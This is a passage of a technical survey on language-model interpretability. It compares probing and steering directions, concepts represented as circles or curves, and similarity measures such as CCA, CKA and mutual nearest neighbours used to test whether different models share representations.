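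*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) takes a different approach to the middle of the network. Attention, which moves information between tokens, also reads hidden states through fixed weight matrices. The paper argues that if a later component reads a feature from a hidden state $h$ as $w^\top h$, the information it uses must lie along $w$ whatever the context. Its theorem concludes that any feature read this way occupies the same subspace in every context. This is close to true by definition, and it concerns only one model, so two models could each have such a subspace without any simple map between them.

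Their experiment is more informative about behaviour. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 but replaced the linear readout with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe trained on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded. So when the readout is nonlinear, a linear probe can work on one model and fail on another that solves the same task.

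### Singling out individual directions

Even an exact linear map $M$, which carries any direction from A to B, doesn't identify the directions that stand for concepts. If a dictionary $D$ rebuilds the hidden states as $h = Dz$, then $h = (DS)(S^{-1}z)$ for any invertible matrix $S$, so $DS$ rebuilds them just as well, and the outputs can't be used to choose between the two dictionaries.

Sparsity can single out one pair of axes when several fit equally well. Suppose texts are either French or formal but never both, with French hidden states along $e_1$ and formal ones along $e_2$. A dictionary with the entries $e_1$ and $e_2$ needs one active entry per text, while one with the axes rotated by 45 degrees needs two. The sparsest pair of axes is then unique, apart from order, sign and length. But if most texts are both French and formal, in varying proportions, the hidden states fill the plane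 and no pair of axes is much sparser than another. If the two always combine in the same proportion, adding a third entry for the combination may give a sparser description than $e_1$ and $e_2$ alone.

Saurez and colleagues offer a reason to expect shared sparse directions. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so the tokens' readout vectors can't all be perpendicular to one another. If each context involves only a few features, it is efficient to build the readout vectors from a common set of feature directions. This makes it plausible that a model has such a set, but it doesn't follow that the set is unique or that a second model would learn the same one.

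Whether sparse autoencoders find a stable dictionary in practice is a separate question, but a good map between two models lets a developer test whether A's dictionary also works for B. If the map were linear and exact, A's dictionary, moved to B by the steering rule, would rebuild B's hidden states with the same activations and therefore the same sparsity. With a fitted map, the developer can measure how many more entries it takes to rebuild them.

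## Does a concept have a single direction even within one model?

Researchers who apply different methods to the same labelled hidden states often get quite different vectors for a concept, and some concepts seem to need a plane or a curve instead of a single direction. Transferring a concept's direction from one model to another assumes that the concept has one direction in each. Researchers who compare models without checking this may mistake variation within each model for a difference between them.

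### Two recipes for one concept

Suppose the hidden states for true answers have average $\bar h_1$ and those for false answers have average $\bar h_0$. The mean difference $\delta = \bar h_1 - \bar h_0$ does not depend on how widely the states scatter around each average. The within-class covariance $S$ measures that scatter. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates within a class, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of coordinates.

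A probe with direction $w$ gives the two classes average scores that differ by $w^\top \delta$, and within each class the scores have variance $w^\top S w$. A good probe makes the gap large relative to the scatter, so it should maximise

$$\frac{(w^\top \delta)^2}{w^\top S w}.$$

Setting the gradient to zero makes $Sw$ proportional to $\delta$, so the best direction is $S^{-1}\delta$, Fisher's linear discriminant. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

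The two recipes can disagree badly even in two dimensions. Let $S = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$ and $\delta = (1, 0.1)$. The class averages differ by one standard deviation in each coordinate, so the coordinates are equally informative, although the second varies much less. The discriminant is $S^{-1}\delta = (1, 10)$, and its cosine with the mean difference is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 1 + 0.1 \cdot 10}{\sqrt{1.01}\,\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.20,$$

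which is an angle of about 79 degrees. A single family of directions joins them:

$$w_\lambda \propto (S + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta .$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the discriminant. As $\lambda$ grows, the identity matrix swamps $S$ and the direction approaches the mean difference.

| $\lambda$ | Direction | Cosine with the mean difference | AUROC for Gaussian classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1, 10)$ | 0.20 | 0.84 |
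| 0.1 | $(1, 1)$ | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Very large | $(1, 0.1)$ | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The discriminant is the better probe, but it may not steer well. Moving a hidden state a distance of 1 along the mean difference shifts each coordinate by about one standard deviation. Moving it the same distance along the discriminant shifts the second coordinate by ten standard deviations, to a region where the model's hidden states rarely lie.

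Under a change of coordinates $h \mapsto Mh$, the mean difference $\delta$ transforms like a steering vector, becoming $M\delta$. The discriminant $S^{-1}\delta$ transforms like a probe, becoming $M^{-\top}S^{-1}\delta$, because $S$ becomes $MSM^\top$. Directions in between follow neither rule exactly unless $M$ is a rotation, because $\lambda I$ stays the same when $S$ changes.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

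Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured both uses for 14 directions along this family in each of three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B). They used the 817 TruthfulQA questions, with their true and false answers, for truthfulness and 2,000 Yelp reviews for sentiment. They computed the directions on half the data and tested them on the other half.

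Steering harder along a direction increases both its intended effect and its side effects, so they compared directions with the side effects held equal. They set each direction's steering strength so that it changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same small KL divergence. They then measured how much the true answer gained on the highest-scoring false one or, for sentiment, how much positive words gained on negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

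They express $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

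Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range of best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the range of best probes did, though the ranges overlapped in four of these. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference failed to steer at all. Neighbouring layers of a model are similar, so these are far fewer than 60 independent confirmations, but the same pattern held when they used identical texts for probing and steering.

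It is less clear whether the mean difference is the best steering vector. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference, but with identical texts that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

Most of these results fit a simple model in which behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference $\delta$. The predicted effect of $w_\lambda$ is then its cosine with $\delta$ times the strength that the side-effect budget allows. Directions near the best probe had cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 with $\delta$, and the budget allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as those along $\delta$. Across the 14 directions, the predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 or above in every model and concept. So a probe seems to steer mainly to the extent that it aligns with the mean difference.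 These directions came from the formula, and probes trained by gradient descent might behave somewhat differently.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a more extreme case. From layer 5 on, a direction perfectly separated real entities from invented ones, but its cosine with the direction that produces a refusal was only 0.12. Recognising an invented name and refusing to answer are arguably two concepts, so the large angle is not very surprising. For output format, by contrast, a single direction could both detect whether JSON was plain or inside a code block and switch between the two. The cosine did not predict which behaviours a probe could steer, because it was near chance for both steerable and unsteerable behaviours when the directions were estimated separately.

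### Many vectors with the same effect

Even someone who only wants to steer a model may not find a unique vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses a linear approximation in which adding a small vector $v$ to the hidden state changes the logits by $Jv$, where the Jacobian $J$ holds the sensitivity of each logit to each coordinate of the hidden state. Under this approximation, adding any $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$ to $v$ does not change the output.

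The algebra is correct, but the premise is hard to satisfy. $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ must have no effect on any prompt. $J$ also has many more rows than columns, so there may be no such vector, only directions with weak effects.

They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they computed a mean difference $v$ from 50 pairs of prompts and added a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to it. They generated text with $v$ alone and with the sum, then scored the trait with ready-made classifiers. They call two vectors behaviourally equivalent if the average scores differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations. Averaged over the traits, the difference was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

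"Equivalent" therefore means similar scores on one trait, even though the outputs differed. When Venkatesh and Kurapath scaled the perpendicular vector to the length of $v$ and measured the logits directly, adding it moved them 54% to 105% as far as adding $v$ did. A vector with $Jv_0 = 0$ would not move them at all. They note that replacing $v$ with a random vector of equal length moved the logits further, and that the perpendicular vector's shift was 0.47 to 0.73 times as large. But that replacement is a move about $\sqrt2$ times as long as adding the perpendicular vector, so we would expect a ratio near 0.71 even without a null space, and Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

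They also estimated the null space of $J$ without computing $J$, using the directions along which hidden states hardly vary over 200 prompts. But a direction with little variance can still matter. In the two-dimensional example, the second coordinate has a hundredth of the variance of the first but carries half of the evidence.

A second comparison was between the mean difference and the direction of greatest variance among the same hidden states. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. The measure compares the two steered texts only with each other, so two vectors that barely changed the trait would also give similar scores. The result would be more striking if both vectors had clearly changed it. The equivalence also failed in some conditions. For truthfulness and agreeableness, one set of prompts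 gave differences of about 0.7, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

Suppose steering with a vector $v$ changes a trait by $g^\top v$ for some fixed $g$. Then all vectors with the same dot product with $g$ change the trait equally, and they fill a space with only one dimension fewer than the whole. So successful steering doesn't show that $v$ is how the model represents the trait, though it is compatible with later layers reading a single direction $g$. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the limit as "representational, not functional", since the vectors do steer.

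### Concepts that need a plane or a curve

For some concepts, no single vector is enough, whatever method is used to find it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar SAE features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found groups in which the days of the week or the months form a circle in calendar order. A single axis cannot preserve this arrangement. For example, if Monday lies at 1 on an axis through the center of an evenly spaced circle, Tuesday and Sunday both lie at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday at −0.90.

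Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, or into parts that are never active together. A feature with two coordinates counts as two-dimensional in their sense only if it isn't reducible. Latitude and longitude might split into two ordinary directions, whereas the weekday circle does not, at least approximately. The circle still lies in a plane, so the finding contradicts only the claim that every concept is one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable examples of such features and were unsure why.

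The models also use the plane. For prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues moved the point for Monday to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the hidden state to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state.

Having the circle doesn't mean that the models calculate by rotating it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" as 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the model's internal representation of the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Two models could therefore have matching circles but use them differently in arithmetic.

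The circle may not be a continuous scale either. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state steadily around it at layer 2. The model's behaviour barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards its neighbours, which suggested that the gaps might represent times of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same length outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

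When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, its hidden state also stayed out of the gap between them, moving inwards along the line from one day to the centre. This partly restores the case for single directions, since each weekday has its own. But seven directions in a plane are not independent, so pushing a hidden state towards Monday also pushes it away from Thursday and Friday.

Other concepts seem to trace curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for colours, ages, temperatures and years at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They call these arrangements manifolds (smooth curves and surfaces), but admit that the word is "partly hope". A curve that fits in three dimensions needs only three well-chosen dictionary entries. The SAEs they trained used many more, which were active on overlapping stretches of the curve.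 On the curve for years, some features were active every ten years and others marked the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. It would explain why steering with one SAE feature often works badly, because the feature follows only a short piece of the curve and a large steering step moves the activation off it. Dilution could also make dictionaries differ between training runs, since a curve can be divided in many ways.

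A concept cone is a different kind of multi-dimensional structure. It contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular vectors in which no weight is negative, and every direction in it is supposed to influence the same behaviour. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for cones that control whether a model affirms or denies simple facts. In the larger models they tested, cones with up to five dimensions worked.

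Finding several perpendicular vectors that all steer is weak evidence that a concept has several dimensions, because five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.45 with the same direction $g$ and could all steer through $g$. Yu and colleagues also removed the directions from the hidden states, which is a stricter test because removing a vector at that angle takes away only a fifth of the component along $g$.

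### Why one vector may be enough

Defenders of single directions can reply that one direction is enough for many tasks. In Yu and colleagues' own experiments, one direction alone flipped nearly all the answers. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding one direction reliably changed the language in which models from several families wrote. Removing that direction left some information about language in place, so it was enough to control the output language but was not the model's whole representation of language.

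For detection, the best evidence comes from *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026), which studied probes for false statements in three models with about 7 billion parameters. A plain logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more elaborate probes. A version of the discriminant with a regularised covariance closed about 73% of the gap between a one-dimensional classifier and one that used all dimensions. Much of the apparent complexity therefore came from the difficulty of estimating $S$ in thousands of dimensions. The data were paired examples, a tidier setting than ordinary use.

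Lee and colleagues also found that detection fell to chance once they removed the mean difference, $\delta$. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing $\delta$ makes the two class averages identical and leaves no difference between them for a linear probe to detect. In the two-dimensional example, removing $\delta$ would also make the discriminant fail, even though it points 79 degrees away from $\delta$. Testing the claim properly would require a probe that can use more than the averages.

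### Predictions for two models

If a concept had a single direction in a model, every sensible method of estimating it would find roughly the same vector. A good map from one model to another would then align that vector with its counterpart about as closely, measured by cosine similarity, as two estimates from different texts align within one model.

If reading and steering need different directions, cosines between models make sense only for vectors computed by the same method. Comparing model A's discriminant with model B's mean difference could give 0.2 even if A and B were the same model. Reading and steering may also transfer unequally. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes usually kept more of their performance than mean differences did when transferred between their three models. A developer should therefore transfer the probe for monitoring and the mean difference for steering.

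If many vectors have the same effect, a steering vector can transfer between models despite a low cosine similarity. A vector mapped from model A to model B could lie 70 degrees from B's own vector and still steer B, provided it has a large enough component along the directions that B's later layers use. Successful steering therefore wouldn't show that the two models share a direction.

Concepts with several dimensions provide the sharpest test of whether models share directions or only subspaces. Suppose a map fitted on text without any weekdays carries model A's weekday plane onto model B's. If the models share only the subspace, the circle of days may be rotated or reflected, with A's Monday landing somewhere between B's Wednesday and Thursday. A few labelled examples would then be enough to correct the alignment, as with the plane of French and formality. If all seven days land on their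 counterparts, the models share every direction in the plane, and the concept satisfies direction-level universality even though no single direction represents it.

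## What do similarity scores show about shared structure?

The weekday test requires a fitted map and labelled examples. Most published claims that models converge rely on a simpler measure, a single number for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. These scores take little effort to compute because they require no labels, but they are easy to misread.

### Three scores and what each one ignores

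Suppose researchers run the same $n$ texts through models A and B, stack the hidden states as the rows of $X$ and $Y$, and centre each column on zero.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of A's coordinates and the weighted sum of B's coordinates that correlate most strongly over the texts. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ have perpendicular unit columns that span the columns of $X$ and $Y$, the canonical correlations $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $Q_Y^\top Q_X$. A common summary is their average square,

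$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{p}\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the width of the narrower model. This is the overlap formula for principal angles, applied to subspaces of the $n$-dimensional space of texts instead of the space of hidden states. The level expected by chance follows in the same way. It is $q/(n-1)$, where $q$ is the width of the other model. With 5,000 texts and a width of 4,096 it is already 0.82, and with 4,096 texts or fewer every canonical correlation is normally 1, whatever the models have learned.

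*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that any similarity score unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same value for every representation with at least as many dimensions as there are texts. SVCCA, a common fix, keeps only the directions of greatest variance before computing the correlations.

Their own proposal was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares tables of inner products. The matrix $XX^\top$ holds the inner product of every pair of texts in model A, and $YY^\top$ holds the same for model B. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is read as one long vector:

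$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) stays the same when a representation is rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, but it can change when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random seeds, while scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) failed to.

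CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Suppose two models each represent texts along two axes. In both models, one axis tracks the language of the text and has a standard deviation of 10. The other axis tracks formality in model A and text length in model B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If the three properties are uncorrelated, CKA is $100^2/(100^2 + 1^2) = 0.9999$, although a formality probe moved from A to B would perform at chance. The two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$ is 0.5. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that such measures often disagree even on whether networks that differ only in their random seed learn similar representations.

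Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) drops the numbers and keeps only the neighbours. If $A_i$ is the set of the $k$ texts closest to text $i$ in model A, and $B_i$ is the same for model B, the score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{|A_1\cap B_1| + \dots + |A_n\cap B_n|}{nk}.$$

| Score | Changes of coordinates it ignores | Level expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (average square) | Any invertible linear map | $q/(n-1)$ |
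| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | Grows with width divided by $n$ |
| mKNN | Anything that keeps each text's nearest neighbours, even if nonlinear | $k/(n-1)$ |

### Why even a perfect score leaves the directions open

Rotation affects none of these scores. If $Y = XR$ for some rotation $R$, then

$$YY^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top .$$

Every inner product, distance and list of neighbours is the same in both models, so all three scores are 1. Model A's French direction $u$ corresponds to $R^\top u$ in model B, which can lie at any angle to $u$. Since the scores are 1 for every $R$, nobody can recover $R$ from them.

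A perfect CKA would still mean that some rotation, with a change of scale, matches the models on those particular texts. But direction-level universality requires a rotation fitted without French texts to also map the French direction correctly. A single CKA score doesn't test this, whether it is computed on all the texts or only on the French and formal ones. In the example of the shared plane, the score on French and formal texts would be 1, even though the map fitted on unrelated text puts the French direction 45 degrees off.

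### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data, objectives or modalities (such as images and text). They gave three main reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for only a few, larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best one, and deep networks favour simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. They defined alignment as agreement between tables of similarities, so their evidence concerns resemblance between representations rather than individual directions.

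"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on many tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were. It then took 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions, ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models, and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. Language models that predicted text better had neighbours that agreed more with those of the vision models.

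The agreement was real but modest. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found a best score of 0.143 for a newer pair of models on the same kind of data, meaning that about 1.4 of the ten neighbours coincided. Chance would give a score of 0.01, or a tenth of a neighbour. The score rose above 0.3 with cleaner captions, and was around 0.5 between two language models.

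When the number of neighbours is fixed, a larger collection tests for finer agreement. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to a million while still comparing ten neighbours, and the link between alignment and language ability weakened strongly. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of the small collection but 0.001% of the large one. Models seem to agree better on rough neighbourhoods than on the very nearest items. Noisy captions also contributed to the weakening. Herbst and colleagues correlated alignment with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found a correlation of 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 with detailed human-written ones. Cutting the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59.

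*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a stronger result than shared neighbours for models that learn by predicting the representation of one view of an input from another. If two modalities depict the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it, the models' solutions are the same up to a rotation. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models, which predict tokens instead.

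### Correcting for width and for the choice of layers

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

One reason is that two sets of random numbers have some accidental correlations, and wider models have more pairs of coordinates in which these can occur. For $n$ texts and pure noise spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the expected CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.8 for 1,024 texts and a width of 4,096. Real hidden states have most of their variance in far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows with width. The chance level of mKNN is $10/1023$, or about 0.01, at any width.

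The other reason is that researchers often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. A model with 32 layers and one with 24 have 768 pairs between them, and the maximum of 768 noisy scores is higher than a typical one. Deeper models have more pairs, which raises the maximum.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems by shuffling:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, $s$.
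2. Shuffle model B's texts so that they no longer match model A's, with the same shuffle in all of B's layers, and keep the maximum again. Repeat this, for example, 200 times.
3. Sort the real maximum together with the shuffled ones and take the 95th percentile as the threshold $\tau$.
4. Report $\max\left(0, \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$, which is 0 at or below the threshold and 1 for perfect agreement.

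A raw score of 0.85 becomes a corrected score of 0.25 if the threshold is 0.80, but 0.83 if the threshold is 0.10. Taking the maximum inside each shuffle is essential, because correcting each pair of layers separately and then choosing the highest score would inflate the result again.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after the best rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For mKNN, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a common global geometry, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

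Their result concerns a trend across modalities, and two language models can still have global geometry in common. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) ran 5,000 sentences through six language models from five vendors and used a variant of CKA to compare their middle layers in 200 dimensions. After the same kind of correction, the median score was 0.907, and no pair scored below 0.83.

A score above the shuffled-text baseline rules out chance, but two models would beat that baseline even if all they shared was a representation of sentence length. CKA also gives most weight to the directions of greatest variance, so two models can score 0.9 and still represent a concept differently if it causes little variance.

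### Shared neighbours without shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper uses a global score that ignores distances. For each model, all 1,024 items are connected by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and the score counts the links that two models' trees share. By chance, two such trees would share about 0.2% of their links.

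After correction for width and layers, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance. The scores also rose with model size, much as mKNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. take this as evidence that convergence isn't only local. But much of the tree is itself local, because it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. Some of the correlation with mKNN therefore comes from how the tree is constructed.

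Next they gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{t}\right),$$

where $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the rescaled distances and a smaller $t$ is stricter. The neighbourhood score kept 85.6% of its value at $t = 1$, 39.2% at $t = 0.1$ and 5.8% at $t = 0.01$. The tree score fell almost in parallel.

The steep fall comes mostly from making $t$ stricter. If the log-distances of shared neighbours differed by 0.16 on average, with an exponential spread, the three figures would be 86%, 38% and 6%. So the distances between neighbours seem to match approximately across models, differing by roughly a sixth. The better evidence for You and colleagues' view is that the advantage of larger models flattened as $t$ became stricter. Agreement on which items are related rose with model size, but agreement on the distances between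 them rose much less clearly.

A rotation preserves all distances, so it cannot match two such models exactly. These figures come from comparing images with text, though, and two language models could match more closely.

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain how nearest neighbours can match even when directions don't. They generated pairs of artificial languages from grammars with several levels. Each pair had the same rules at the upper levels, which stand for meaning, and different rules and symbols at the lower levels, which stand for words and surface syntax. The best possible next-token predictor infers the hidden upper-level symbols from the tokens, then works back down to the next token. In a network that carries out these steps layer by layer, the representations of translations are most similar in the middle layers,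 which represent the shared symbols. Transformers trained on the artificial data showed the same pattern, as did pairs trained separately, one on each language.

In Doshi and colleagues' idealised network, the two languages occupy perpendicular blocks of coordinates. A probe for a shared symbol in one language would therefore be useless in the other, even though nearest neighbours match across the two. The researchers tested this in trained models by fitting a linear probe on one language and applying it unchanged to the other. The probe transferred only when the training data included sentences that mixed the languages, however much data there was. Halving the rate of mixing doubled the amount of data needed for transfer.

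In all three studies, shared neighbours are the most robust finding, and none shows that models share individual directions. The failed probe is a reason not to infer shared directions from a similarity score. It doesn't show that a tool built for one model can't be used on another, because Doshi and colleagues reused the probe without fitting a map, which no one would attempt between separate models. Anchor texts link two models much as sentences that mix two languages link those languages within one model.

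### Subspaces tied to a task

Similarity scores over whole hidden states mostly reflect whatever varies most, so some researchers first isolate the part of those states that matters for a task. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, did this for 50 models from six architecture families on three sets of exam-style questions (MMLU, MedQA and AGIEval). For each model and benchmark, they extracted the low-dimensional subspace that linearly separates correct answers from wrong ones. On the same benchmark, the subspaces of unrelated models had similarities of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. On different benchmarks, the subspaces were nearly perpendicular, with partial overlap where the benchmarks required similar skills.

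A random subspace is a weak control here. All readouts for a benchmark are trained on the same answers, so two accurate readouts will agree to some extent even if the models represent the questions quite differently. A better control would compare readouts trained on the same arbitrary labels. Kim and Lee's similarity score also doesn't depend on coordinates, so a score of 0.87 can't show that one model's readout would work in another.

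The difference between benchmarks is harder to explain away, and it also appears within single models. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) computed a direction for correctness from each of three benchmarks: school science questions, high-school biology and TruthfulQA. In five models, no two of these directions had a cosine above 0.31, and most cosines were between −0.17 and 0.17. Noise in the estimates lowers the cosines somewhat. Still, a monitor built to detect wrong science answers can't be relied on to catch common misconceptions like those in TruthfulQA, even in the same model. If the monitor fails on a new model with different questions, the cause may be the questions rather than the model.

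### Ten dimensions and eighteen concepts

*Beyond Language* derives its "reasoning subspace" from a smaller set of 324 inputs. They express 18 concepts, such as modus ponens and the greatest common divisor, with three examples in each of six forms: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. For each of five models, the researchers averaged each concept's hidden states over all forms and examples, then kept the ten directions along which the 18 averages varied most. They call this subspace format-agnostic because it mostly separates inputs by concept and hardly by form.

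Within each model, they replaced these ten dimensions of one form's hidden state with those from another form of the same concept. On average, 90% to 96% of the model's top ten next tokens stayed the same, compared with 60% to 74% when they replaced the ten directions of greatest variance. But replacing ten random directions preserved about 99% of them, so a high figure alone could mean that the directions hardly matter. Removing the subspace changed the predictions, though less than removing five dimensions that separate the forms.

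The average canonical correlation between models ranged from 0.79 for GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B to 0.92 for two Qwen models. The paper doesn't give a chance level. If the 324 inputs were independent, two unrelated ten-dimensional subspaces would have an average squared correlation of $10/323 \approx 0.03$, so their average correlation would be at most 0.18.

However, the inputs are not independent, because they come in 18 groups, one for each concept. Suppose an input's position in the subspace depended only on its concept. After centring, patterns over 18 concepts fill 17 dimensions, and each model's ten coordinates span ten of them. Two ten-dimensional subspaces of a 17-dimensional space must share at least three dimensions, so at least three canonical correlations would be exactly 1. The average squared correlation expected by chance would be $10/17 = 0.59$, so the average correlation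 would be between 0.59 and 0.77.

That is uncomfortably close to 0.79. The true chance level is probably lower, because inputs for the same concept differ within the subspace. Shuffling whole concepts, while keeping each concept's inputs together, would give the correct chance level. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped samples need restricted shuffles of this kind.

Even a correlation well above chance wouldn't show that the axes match, because CCA gives the same result whichever axes are used. The agreement in distances between the 18 averages is better evidence of shared structure because it involves no fitting between the models. It could be tested directly by fitting a rotation on 17 concepts and checking whether it maps the eighteenth to its counterpart in the other model.

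### One subspace, different directions

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) measured subspaces and directions separately. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. The same layers process both languages, so their directions can be compared without fitting a map between them.

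Addition alone doesn't reveal which number a word stands for. If someone doubled every number in one language, 3 + 4 = 7 would become 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct. There are 12,656 relabellings that preserve addition (including the one that changes nothing), and they can move any answer to any other. Subtraction identifies zero, because any number minus itself is zero. Taking the larger of two numbers identifies all of them, because relabelling can change which number is larger. For example, doubling turns 56 and 57 into 112 and 1, which reverses their order.

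For each language, Riemenschneider and Frank averaged the final hidden states for each answer and found the eight directions along which these averages vary most. They compared the two languages' subspaces by the average cosine of their principal angles. They also measured the cosine between the two languages' vectors for the same answer. Finally, with the transformer frozen, they trained a linear probe to detect a particular answer in one language and tested it in the other. Each row below gives averages over 20 models.

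| Training tasks | Subspace overlap | Cosine for matching answers | Transferred probe for answer 0 (accuracy) | Transferred probe for answer 1 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.944 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.855 | 0.039 (0.792 for zero) | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Addition and maximum | 0.924 | 0.843 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| *Chance* | 0.211 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With addition alone, the languages share almost the whole subspace, yet a probe moved between them does no better than chance. The models also use this subspace. Removing the directions found in one language cut accuracy in the other by 0.989, while removing the corresponding directions of a separately trained model cut it by 0.001. With subtraction, only the probe for zero transfers. Overlap is high in every row, so it doesn't reveal these differences.

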